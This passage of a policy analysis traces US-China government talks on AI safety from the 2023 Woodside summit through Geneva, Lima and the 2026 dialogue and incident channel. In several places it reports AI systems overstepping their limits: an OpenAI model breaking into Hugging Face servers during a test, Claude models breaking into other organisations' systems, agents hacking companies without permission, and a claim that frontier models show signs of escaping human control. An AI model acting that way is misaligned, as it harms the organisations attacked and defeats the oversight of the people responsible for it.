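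5. **A specific proposal.** Officials have had to agree among themselves on a text, and they risk a public refusal.
6. **A concession.** The government gives up something it wanted, such as a link between AI safety and chip controls.
7. **Matching rules at home.** The government makes its own companies do what it is asking of the other country.

The order is only approximate. A government risks little by proposing something it expects the other side to reject. It may also regulate AI at home for reasons unrelated to the talks, such as controlling what its citizens read. Domestic rules should still rank high because they bear on Putnam's problem of involuntary defection. A government that can already compel its companies to report accidents is better able to keep a promise to share those reports.

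### China's declarations and domestic rules

China has a long record of general statements on AI. In October 2023, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles for all countries. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, lists the initiative alongside two versions of a safety governance framework and a global action plan. Their common theme is balancing development and safety.

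A third version of the safety framework followed in September 2026. In *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, Zhang (张, 2026) interviewed Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the group AI Safety Connect. Miailhe said that the new version listed loss of control and malicious use among the risks. He praised its direction but thought that China needed to develop the framework further and work more with other countries. These frameworks are non-binding guidance for industry.

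Xi has repeated the message in person. In July 2026 he called for shared rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. On 18 November he urged Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). The next day he told Trump that the two countries should keep the technology under human control. According to EconoTimes, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of that meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

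The most striking Chinese statement appeared that same week in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement, AI might develop goals that people don't expect and could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also warned that automated military command systems leave less time for decisions, so a machine's error could quickly escalate a conflict.

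According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post also gives reasons for caution, since some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and Qing Yuan did not call for slower development. On the ladder, the essay still counts as general praise for cooperation. It may have some practical effect inside China, though, because officials and scholars can now cite a Party journal when they raise the subject.

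China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has been more concrete. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of one of its departments, described four areas of work on AI safety at a press conference on 3 November. Zhou (周, 2026) reported in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* that the first is a legal system for AI. The agency wants to speed up work on a comprehensive law, write safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, and review the rules regularly because the technology changes fast.

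Wang's second area would make compliance easier for companies. It includes transition periods before new rules take effect and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can test products under supervision and with more tolerance for mistakes. Another area, shared responsibility, would require companies to manage risks better, disclose them promptly, and report safety incidents and software weaknesses. The last area covers effects on society, including job losses, deepfakes and emotional dependence on chatbots.

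Of these plans, incident reporting bears most directly on the US-China talks, because Beijing cannot warn Washington about an accident that a Chinese company has kept secret. But Wang was describing work for a five-year plan that runs to 2030. He spoke of encouraging companies to report and announced no penalties for those that don't. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (财新网, 2026) reported the next day that China still had no single national law on AI.

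China does have binding rules on parts of AI safety. Its 2023 measures on generative AI services and 2025 measures on labelling AI-generated content apply to companies, and the World Internet Conference report presents them as a way to reduce risks through labels and safety assessments. Both deal mainly with what the public sees. The 2023 measures exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so they do not cover a powerful model that misbehaves in a laboratory before release.

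The evidence of China's support is therefore uneven across the ladder. China offers plenty of general praise, Xi gave his officials a mandate in May 2026, and China accepted a date in September. The evidence for technical staff is weaker, because China chose diplomats for Geneva. It accepted an incident channel without relief from chip controls, which may count as a small concession if Chinese officials had wanted to trade one for the other. China has more binding domestic rules than the US federal government, but few deal with loss of control.

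### American doctrine and federal testing

American officials talk about AI mainly as a contest. The White House titled its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. In early September 2026, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). Less than two weeks later, Washington proposed the alert system to Beijing.

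If Chinese officials had judged Washington by its language alone, they would not have expected that offer. The tough language and the offer are compatible, however, because a government that thinks it is in a race may be especially worried about mistaking an accident for an attack. Tough language can also help at home. *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (2018) describes how American presidents with a dovish reputation lack credibility when they argue for arms reductions, but can overcome this by winning the support of well-informed legislators. A president with a hawkish reputation does not start with that handicap. In Putnam's terms, Bessent's warnings may have made more agreements acceptable at home, though nothing shows that this was his purpose.

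Trump seems to object to global AI rules but to be open to an arrangement with China alone. In Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global regulation that could "control or stifle" AI, though EconoTimes reports that he also spoke of harmful elements that needed careful management. The next day, according to jacquesthibs, he said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". He has not explained which guardrails he meant, so the remark still expresses only general support.

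Trump's administration has done more on domestic AI testing than its language suggests. In June 2026 he signed an executive order that asks companies to let the government assess frontier models for up to 30 days before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) described the order as a sharp change of direction. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) explained that national security agencies could get early access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities, but that companies may decline and the government gains no power to approve or block a release.

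The administration completed the details of its AI testing framework in August, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The tests cover models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), and the government settled on them only weeks after AI agents acting without permission had broken into companies' systems. Measured from the order to the testing framework, Washington moved quickly, taking about two months.

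Outsiders could see little of the result. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported in August that many details remained confidential. The government had still not published the framework in September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, objected to relying on trust in institutions. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for evidence that others can verify.

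The administration has shown little interest in making the tests compulsory. On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit to Washington ended, it presented another executive order and an agreement with AI companies. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. This approach costs the companies less and lets the government move faster, but it leaves an American president in a weak position to promise China anything that depends on the companies' cooperation.

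The United States therefore ranks below China on general praise but above it on technical staff and specific proposals. Trump has given US officials a mandate, and Bessent has been a visible lead. Washington has made no public concession on chips. Federal testing takes place and has a deadline, but companies can refuse to take part.

Neither government has yet set up at home what the incident channel would require. China plans to have companies report incidents but has not finished the law. The United States tests models' abilities before release, but an accident could happen months afterward.

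### Why Washington made the specific proposal

Chinese leaders and official writers have said more than their US counterparts about the dangers of AI and the need for cooperation, but Washington made the specific public proposal of 2026. A single proposal is too little evidence for a general rule about how either government behaves.

The contrast also depends on looking only at what the two governments offered each other. China took a specific step elsewhere in 2026 by setting up an international AI body in Shanghai. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, lists creating commitments and serving as costly signals among the main ways such bodies can influence governments.

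At his November press conference, Wang also called for countries to coordinate on notices of software weaknesses, risk warnings and emergency responses, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (新浪财经, 2026). These are close to the incident channel's purposes, but Wang was addressing all countries and wanted them to work within multilateral frameworks. He also spoke six weeks after the Americans made their proposal in New York, so his remarks cannot show that Beijing had the idea first.

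The one private Chinese proposal to become public is the suggestion in May of a formal mechanism led by Bessent and Liao Min. It shows that Chinese officials were willing to specify who should talk, although it did not cover what the two sides would do about a particular risk. China may have made other proposals in private. American officials brief reporters before major meetings more readily than Chinese officials do, so American ideas are more likely to reach the newspapers.

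The September agreement covers the benefits of AI as well as its risks, according to the text quoted in *中国给AI装上"安全阀* (凤凰网, 2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix. Chinese officials usually insist on discussing development alongside safety, so they may have asked for that wording. But Trump also likes to stress the benefits, so either side could have added it.

Secrecy also complicates the comparison because it hides weaknesses on the American side as well as possible offers on the Chinese side. In September, news reports said that Washington had proposed an alert system, but the framework it uses to test its own models had not been made public. The proposal made the United States look more open than it was at home.

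Different negotiating habits explain more. Qing Yuan advised governments to leave harder subjects for later and begin with less sensitive ones, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and public services. Completing practical projects in these areas would build the trust governments need for difficult work. An official who followed this advice would not open by proposing an exchange of information about failures in frontier models.

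The essay is only indirect evidence about the talks with Washington, though. Qing Yuan was writing about global governance and published the advice two months after the New York meeting. Beijing also accepted the American proposal within days, which suggests that its officials did not consider the subject too sensitive. They may have preferred that someone else raise it.

Chinese officials may also have seen less need for a proposal. Phoenix introduced the planning agency's measures as a response to alarms from Silicon Valley, and both of its examples involved American companies. An OpenAI model had broken into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic had found three cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. A government that saw these incidents mainly as an American problem might reasonably wait for the Americans to suggest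 a remedy. This fits Sullivan's view that Chinese leaders were sincere about cooperation but felt less urgency than Washington did.

Habit and low urgency seem more likely explanations than hidden Chinese offers, since the one private proposal known so far concerned the format of the talks. The first two are hard to tell apart in the early months, because both would lead Beijing to speak in general terms and let Washington go first. Over time, officials who start with easy subjects to build trust should raise hard ones themselves, such as which incidents call for an alert, who will answer at night and when the two sides will test the line. Officials who felt little urgency would keep leaving those questions to the Americans.

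## The Geneva meeting of 2024 and the gap that followed

The Biden administration had already tried to turn a promise between leaders into regular talks on AI. The effort produced one meeting, in Geneva, and later one agreed sentence about nuclear weapons. The next official round came 28 months after Geneva, under a different US president, and people who know the talks give different reasons for the delay.

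### What Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, in which the leaders affirm the need to address the risks of advanced systems and improve safety "through U.S.-China government talks". Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reports the same agreement without adding a date, an agenda or the rank of the officials who would meet. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement a modest result and found China's full statement vaguer than the American one.

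A participant in Track 2 talks told DefenseScoop that AI probably wouldn't have been among the summit's seven results without those unofficial meetings. The subject was so complicated that officials on both sides first had to feel comfortable recommending it to their leaders.

Before the summit, outside experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that AI in nuclear command could prove a key point of agreement. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council staffer, predicted that any deal with China would be "low-hanging fruit". The leaders announced nothing about AI in nuclear command on the day of the summit.

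According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, also seemed serious about an emergency line for AI. The American readout does not mention one. If the article is right, the idea behind the incident channel was almost three years old when Bessent proposed the channel in New York.

### How preparation narrowed the agenda

The Woodside promise gave officials a mandate, but they still had to work out what the talks were for. Sullivan and Wang Yi discussed this in Bangkok in January 2024, during 12 hours of meetings over two days. Afterward an American official told reporters to expect the AI talks in the spring but could not give a date (White House, 2024 transcript). Other promises from Woodside were further along. The two countries' top military officers had held a video meeting in December, and a joint working group on illegal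 drugs was about to start.

In April, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken said in Beijing that the AI talks would take place in the coming weeks. The Washington Examiner's *US and China to launch AI dialogue 'in the coming weeks'* quotes him describing a meeting where the two sides would share their views on the risks and how to manage them.

American officials lowered expectations further just before the meeting. Han (2024) reported in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* that they wanted to discuss technical risks and how each country defined "risk" and "safety", and expected no joint statement. One official said the talks were not about promoting "any form of technical collaboration" and that American technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation", according to Martina and Hunnicutt (2024).

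These limits helped protect the administration from the charge that it was helping a rival. But they also ruled out bargaining over export controls, the subject that mattered most to the Chinese delegation. China's agenda covered technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last item was broad enough to include export controls.

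### Seven hours in Geneva

About nine officials from each side met for seven hours at a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024. The Japan Times (2024) reports that both delegations stressed a shared wish to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war triggered by a computer. Neither government mentioned nuclear weapons in its readout.

The American readout, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), described the discussion as "candid and constructive". The US delegation argued that AI had to be safe, secure and trustworthy before countries could benefit from it. The delegation raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), and wanted to keep lines of communication open. Watson left out China's complaints about export controls and its views on global governance.

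The Chinese Foreign Ministry wrote in its readout, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, that Chinese officials wanted the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI and had expressed a "stern stance" on American restrictions. The ministry left out the American accusation of misuse. Each government mentioned only its own complaints in its readout.

The governments issued no joint text, and neither readout gave a date for another round. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) notes that observers had expected this. Four attendees were more disappointed. They told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans had arrived with high hopes and that the Chinese delegation had dismissed their concerns about runaway AI as academic.

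Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, gives the meeting a little more credit. He concedes that it had no significant results but says the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. He doesn't name those areas.

A second round still seemed likely that summer. Sullivan and Wang met again near Beijing on 27 and 28 August and agreed to hold one "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). This time the American account was the vaguer one. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) mentions only "next steps" on AI safety and risk.

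### The nuclear sentence in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

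Most of what is known about the negotiation comes from Sullivan, who writes that the statement took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Chinese officials distrust American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so an agreement with Washington would show a difference between Beijing and Moscow. When a reporter in Lima asked whether China's position had moved, Sullivan replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

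Brookings sees less bargaining in the announcement. In its account, each government already thought human control was a good idea for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only the announcement's timing and context.

Both accounts could be right, because China may have changed what it was willing to say without changing how its forces operate. The United States had pledged in 2022 to keep a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons, but China's military had not, the analyst Paul Scharre said in Keaten's *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (2024). The Lima sentence therefore added almost nothing to what Washington had already promised, but it was a new public position for Beijing. A reporter at Sullivan's briefing recalled that China had declined to join a similar declaration in Seoul months earlier.

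Sullivan's dates also put the start of the nuclear negotiation before the Geneva meeting. Woodside and Lima were a year and a day apart, so a negotiation of more than a year must have begun by about the time of Woodside, six months before Geneva. The Geneva dialogue may have helped, but the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* goes further and credits it with producing the Lima agreement.

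Nobody outside the two governments can verify that they are keeping to the statement. Inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but Sullivan points out that it is far harder to count algorithms or work out everything an algorithm can do. Nuclear command systems are also among the most secret systems any country has, and engineers can change their software after an inspection.

Even complete access would not settle what "human control" means, because the leaders did not define it. Suppose an AI system analyses satellite data, reports that missiles are approaching and recommends a launch, and a president has six minutes to decide. The president would make the decision with little to go on besides the system's output, and the Lima sentence does not rule this out.

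The Los Angeles Times report therefore overstates the accord by describing it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in those systems is unrealistic. He would build on the Lima accord with more detailed, operational rules for assessing and controlling the risks, and would bring in Britain, France and Russia.

Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, but that the two countries had to "start somewhere". He also said he had no assurances that Trump's team would carry the agreement forward.

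### Why no second round followed

Biden was president for the first eight of the 28 months between the two rounds, and Trump for the other 20. Some of the usual explanations for the gap fit one period much better than the other.

Many American accounts, including Singer's, blame the mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author takes part in Track 2 exchanges, reports that some people on the American side complained privately about the mismatch. It helps explain why the first meeting went badly, but not why there wasn't another. Both governments knew about the problem by August 2024, when China announced that they had agreed to meet again, and Beijing could have sent different people to a second meeting.

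The two sides also disagreed about what the talks should cover. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials found American worries about loss of control "a bit abstract" and not very relevant to how AI was spreading in China. Geopolitechs describes a similar divide in Track 2 talks, where Chinese participants focus on chip restrictions, content rules and copyright, while Americans worry about models that deceive people or escape control. Some Chinese experts ask why a country without a basic federal framework for AI should lead the conversation on safety.

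That disagreement probably made a second round less attractive to both sides, but they still cooperated at the United Nations. By the Lima summit, each government had co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI, despite their different views on global governance.

Chinese anger at export controls is harder to test as a cause of the gap because it barely changed. Chinese officials protested in Geneva. In August, Wang urged Washington to end its "suppression" of China in technology, and the same readout announced the second round. Xi objected to the controls in Lima on the same day he endorsed the nuclear sentence. Sullivan says Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap, and the chip restrictions must have strengthened that suspicion. But Chinese officials made the same complaint during both the successes and the failures of 2024, so anger at the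 controls cannot explain the gap by itself.

Sullivan saw little urgency in Beijing, which fits the Biden months better. A government that regarded the talks as "a longer-term process", as he puts it, might well agree to meet "at an appropriate time". But Remler, who was in Geneva, doubts Chinese claims of little interest in AGI or little knowledge of its risks. If he is right, some of the indifference may have been a negotiating position.

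Timing also made a second round less likely. Officials had needed six months to get from Woodside to Geneva. At the same pace, they would have met again in mid-November 2024, after Trump had won the election. Even Sullivan's trip to Beijing happened later than planned because the two sides could not find an earlier date, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Administration Travel* (2024). The lack of a second round in Biden's last eight months after Geneva therefore looks more like a slow process running out of time than a collapse of the talks.

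The change of administration is the most convincing explanation for the other twenty months. An analysis from RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned a week after Geneva that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. Sullivan says he told Trump's incoming team they "should really pick up that dialogue" but found them "far more laissez-faire" and not particularly interested.

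Sullivan has a reason to blame his successors, since the talks were partly his project, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* gives much the same account. It describes the new administration as lukewarm about the dialogue and more concerned with chips and computing power.

Meanwhile, China was willing to discuss AI with another Western government. It held an official dialogue with Britain in Beijing in May 2025, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and several of the ministries that had gone to Geneva took part. At Davos in January 2026, three months before Washington showed any public interest, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official US-China talks. These examples don't prove that Beijing would have accepted an American invitation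 in 2025, but they make it hard to blame the whole gap on Chinese reluctance.

According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers think Washington seeks guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when the lead is overwhelming. This view does not fit 2023, when the Biden administration wanted to talk even though the American lead was probably larger than in 2026.

The length of the gap depended more on how the Trump administration saw the danger than on the change of president, since Trump later revived the talks. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that the administration's attitude had "all changed in the past few weeks", after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing.

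### Three promises from one summit

AI, illegal drugs and military communication were the three main areas in which Biden and Xi promised practical cooperation at Woodside. Cooperation in all three depended on the same two leaders and had to continue despite the same disputes over Taiwan and technology, so comparing them is useful.

Drug control and military contacts progressed further in a year than the AI talks did. By the time of the Lima summit, officials had met once on AI, while China had placed 55 dangerous synthetic drugs and precursor chemicals under legal control and the two militaries had resumed high-level contacts, including between regional commanders.

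One difference was that the leaders created a working group on drugs and reopened existing military channels, but for AI they agreed only to hold talks. Another was that governments can ban a chemical more easily than they can agree on what makes an AI model dangerous. Even an established channel did not guarantee that talks would continue, since Beijing suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024.

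The mandate from Woodside was enough to bring officials to Geneva, and another negotiation between the two governments added one sentence in Lima. Neither gave the AI talks a schedule or a permanent staff, so when Biden left office in January 2025, the talks stopped without Trump's team having to cancel anything.

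## The 2026 talks, from Beijing to Shenzhen

The second attempt at AI talks, like the first, began with a promise between two presidents. This time the leaders met three times in six months, so their officials had repeated deadlines. But at each stage, one government claimed more than the other put in writing.

### Beijing in May

China announced on 19 May that Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing to a dialogue on AI. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun made the announcement in reply to a question at a daily briefing, according to Xinhua. He gave no date, agenda or participants' names, but said the "two leading AI powers" needed to promote the technology's development and improve its governance.

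The White House had published its own summary, the *Fact Sheet* (2026), two days earlier, on 17 May. It covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, beef, poultry, rare earths, Iran and North Korea. It presents two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, as the "cornerstone" of the agreement. It does not mention AI.

Bessent had already told CNBC in Beijing that the two governments would set up a protocol on powerful models, so the administration was not hiding the subject. In the fact sheet's title, it promised results for "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry", and a plan to hold talks on AI offered those groups nothing yet. Still, leaving AI out of the fact sheet gave the new dialogue a weaker written record than the old one, which both governments had included in their summaries of the 2023 Woodside summit.

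The Beijing summit gave officials a deadline. At the state dinner on 14 May, Trump invited Xi to the White House on 24 September, and CSIS expected the two to meet four times before the end of the year. Stanford University's DigiChina *Forum*, which collected specialists' reactions to the visit, called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain. At that point the two sides had agreed to talk, though mainly China had confirmed this in public, and they had no process for doing so.

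### New York in September

Reuters reported on 21 July that the governments were planning an AI dialogue. According to Asia Times (2026), frontier model risks and intellectual property protection were set to top the agenda of the September summit. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held a video call in July, in which the vice premier complained about recent American trade curbs, according to a headline in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

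Bessent and He met in New York on 20 September, four days before the leaders' talks in Washington. Afterward Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), he said he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" and compared AI to other cross-border activities, where he thought more transparency would help.

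US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, standing beside Bessent, announced that the two sides had agreed to put the Board of Trade into operation. "Today those notions have become reality," he said of the ideas from Beijing. On AI, the American side had only a proposal, with no Chinese answer it could announce. George Chen of The Asia Group nevertheless told reporters that the notification mechanism was an "initial outcome" of the talks, which was several days premature.

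The Chinese account of the same meeting said much less about AI. Xinhua's report, republished in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers trade until its last sentence, which says only that the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". It does not mention the American proposal. China Daily's editors still put AI in the headline, so they probably did not consider the subject minor or embarrassing. More likely, the report was brief because Beijing had not yet decided how to respond.

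On 24 September, Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong said the New York meeting had included the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, a series of meetings between their trade teams. New York was the eighth round. He Yadong reported "multiple points of consensus" on trade, but about AI he said only that the dialogue had taken place, Global Times reported.

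His remark helps to explain why both governments wrote of the "next" exchange in a dialogue they had announced as new in the Washington agreement. If New York was the first exchange, the November meeting would be the second. By this count, the Trump administration's talks took about four months to go from a leaders' promise to a first meeting, compared with six for the Biden administration's. But the Biden administration's meeting in Geneva was a full day on AI, while the New York session was part of a trade meeting.

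### The two texts from Washington

In his 24 September social media post about leaving AI "exactly where it is", Trump added, "That is China's position also." Bloomberg took the post to mean he expected no moves toward guardrails, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

Xi took a slightly different position in his remarks later that day. He proposed that the two sides continue their AI dialogue, "exchange views on risks and benefits" and guard together against misuse, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. The official texts released after the visit use almost the same words as Xi about risks and benefits, so officials probably either settled much of the AI passage before the leaders met or wrote it around Xi's phrasing.

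The outcome was still compatible with Trump's post. A dialogue and a line for reporting incidents do not limit what any company or army may do with AI, so both leaders could accept them without agreeing to any guardrails.

The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit shortly before midnight on Friday 25 September, Washington time. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) carried the Chinese announcement about six hours later. The fullest Chinese text is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and the State Council, China's cabinet, published the AI passage in the same words. The governments did not issue a joint document, so the agreement consists of what the two versions have in common.

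| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
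| Incident channel | The two countries agreed to establish it | The two sides agree to establish it |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No corresponding point |

The versions match on the main points. Both governments agreed on a dialogue, a subject, a channel and another exchange before the end of the year. That is more than they had after Woodside, when they agreed only to hold talks.

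The small difference in dates could have mattered, because a meeting in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. Read strictly, "by November" means before the month begins, though Americans often use it loosely for any time up to the end of the month. Most readers would have accepted a mid-November meeting as consistent with both texts.

The verbs also differ. "Established" describes something that already exists, which fits an American view that the dialogue had begun in New York, while the Chinese wording describes something the two sides had agreed to set up. Neither government claimed that the incident channel existed yet.

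In the Chinese text, AI is the seventh of eight points on the results of the visit, after drug enforcement and before the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. Its position may not reflect its importance, since the fourth point is about remembering the Second World War. The wording is better evidence of AI's standing. In the point on trade, the two heads of state endorse what their teams have done and "give instructions that they be implemented". In the point on AI, "the two sides agree", with no instruction from either leader. Chinese officials would be unlikely to treat something their president had announced as optional, but the trade teams received a clearer order.

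China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs adds, in a separate paragraph after the eight points, that the two militaries want to finish their planned memorandum on crisis communications "as soon as possible". The paragraph does not mention AI, and neither government explained how the military arrangement would relate to the AI channel if an AI system caused a military incident.

The largest gap in both texts is that they don't define "incident". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. The texts also leave out who would take part in the dialogue, how often they would meet and what they would do about the risks they discussed. Intellectual property, which was supposed to be near the top of the agenda, is missing from both passages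 on AI.

Bessent's descriptions of the channel changed. In New York he limited it to incidents that could affect national security, a limit that does not appear in the Washington texts. By November he was speaking of serious incidents involving a country's own models. If criminals in a third country altered a Chinese model that anyone can download and used it to attack an American hospital, the first description would cover the attack only if it could affect national security, and the last only if the altered copy still counted as a Chinese model.

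### How AI became "super intelligence"

Trump coined the new name after complaining on social media about the term AI. *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (The News International, 2026) reported that he used it at the United Nations General Assembly in the week of Xi's visit. Within days the White House announced that Xi had accepted it too, and some news outlets reported this as an outcome of the summit. For example, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed to call AI super intelligence.

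China's official texts do not support that claim. None of the eight points concerns terminology, and the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, eight weeks later, still used "artificial intelligence (AI)". Xi may not have objected when Trump used his preferred term in conversation, and American officials may have taken that as agreement. If Xi did promise to adopt the name, his government has not adopted it.

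The name could also cause confusion in the talks. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability, which would make an "SI incident" an extraordinary event, but the administration uses the term for any AI. An official who has to decide quickly whether to raise a malfunctioning trading program on the channel would need to know which sense applies. The Chinese text avoids this problem, but it doesn't define "AI incidents" either.

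The disagreement over the name is trivial in itself. It is useful mainly for judging how to read American claims about what Xi has accepted, because the same pattern recurred in November over a much more serious matter.

### Between the summits

Trump qualified the Washington agreement on 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended. He said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to beat their Chinese competitors. "We're leading now over China and everyone else," he said, "and I want to keep it that way." KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* also reports his comment that the United States already worked with Xi's government "in so many ways".

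Trump did not cancel the dialogue or the channel. Together, his remarks gave American officials a narrow mandate. They could exchange views with the Chinese and arrange for the two countries to warn each other about accidents, but the president had not publicly supported negotiating rules.

Bessent set out a somewhat broader programme on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit organisation. He said that the United States had begun the new dialogue at Trump's direction, to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he expected three things from it:

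- an exchange of best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release;
- work on keeping human judgment in command of the technology;
- a direct channel through which either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents.

The first of these was a new public aim of the September agreement, because neither government had mentioned testing in its text. It is also the most practical. American and Chinese specialists could compare, for instance, how long they test a model for hacking ability and what result would delay its release. Neither government would have to restrict anything, so the subject fits even Trump's narrow mandate.

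The channel had not advanced since September. More than six weeks after the two governments agreed to set it up, Bessent still listed it as something he expected.

Bessent had more to say about trade in the same speech, including an understanding on tariffs for $30 billion of goods in each direction and a new working group on barriers to farm trade. He was addressing an American audience that favours good relations with China, and he spoke for both countries in describing what "the two sides" expected. Chinese officials had not publicly confirmed the first item on his list.

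### Shenzhen and the claim about military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to Xinhua's account, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control". In the same account, Xi said cooperation on drugs, illegal immigration and telephone fraud had produced positive results, but on AI he described only what the countries should do.

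The Chinese account contains one new agreement, to draw up an action plan for what both governments call a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". The plan could include AI, but the account does not specify the plan's contents or mention weapons, armed forces or military decisions in connection with AI.

The next day, back from Shenzhen, Bessent gave a very different impression. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". According to AsiaOne, he counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements and said that competition over AI would not affect it.

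If both governments confirmed such an agreement, it would go well beyond the statement Biden and Xi made in Lima, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would also cover conventional war, including air strikes, naval operations and large drone attacks.

However, his wording leaves the scope uncertain. He began with "any" military decision and then narrowed it to "major military actions". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a commander ordered a thousand drones into the air and let their software choose the targets, the operation would satisfy the last version, because a human launched it. But it would break the first, because no human took part in the decision to strike each target.

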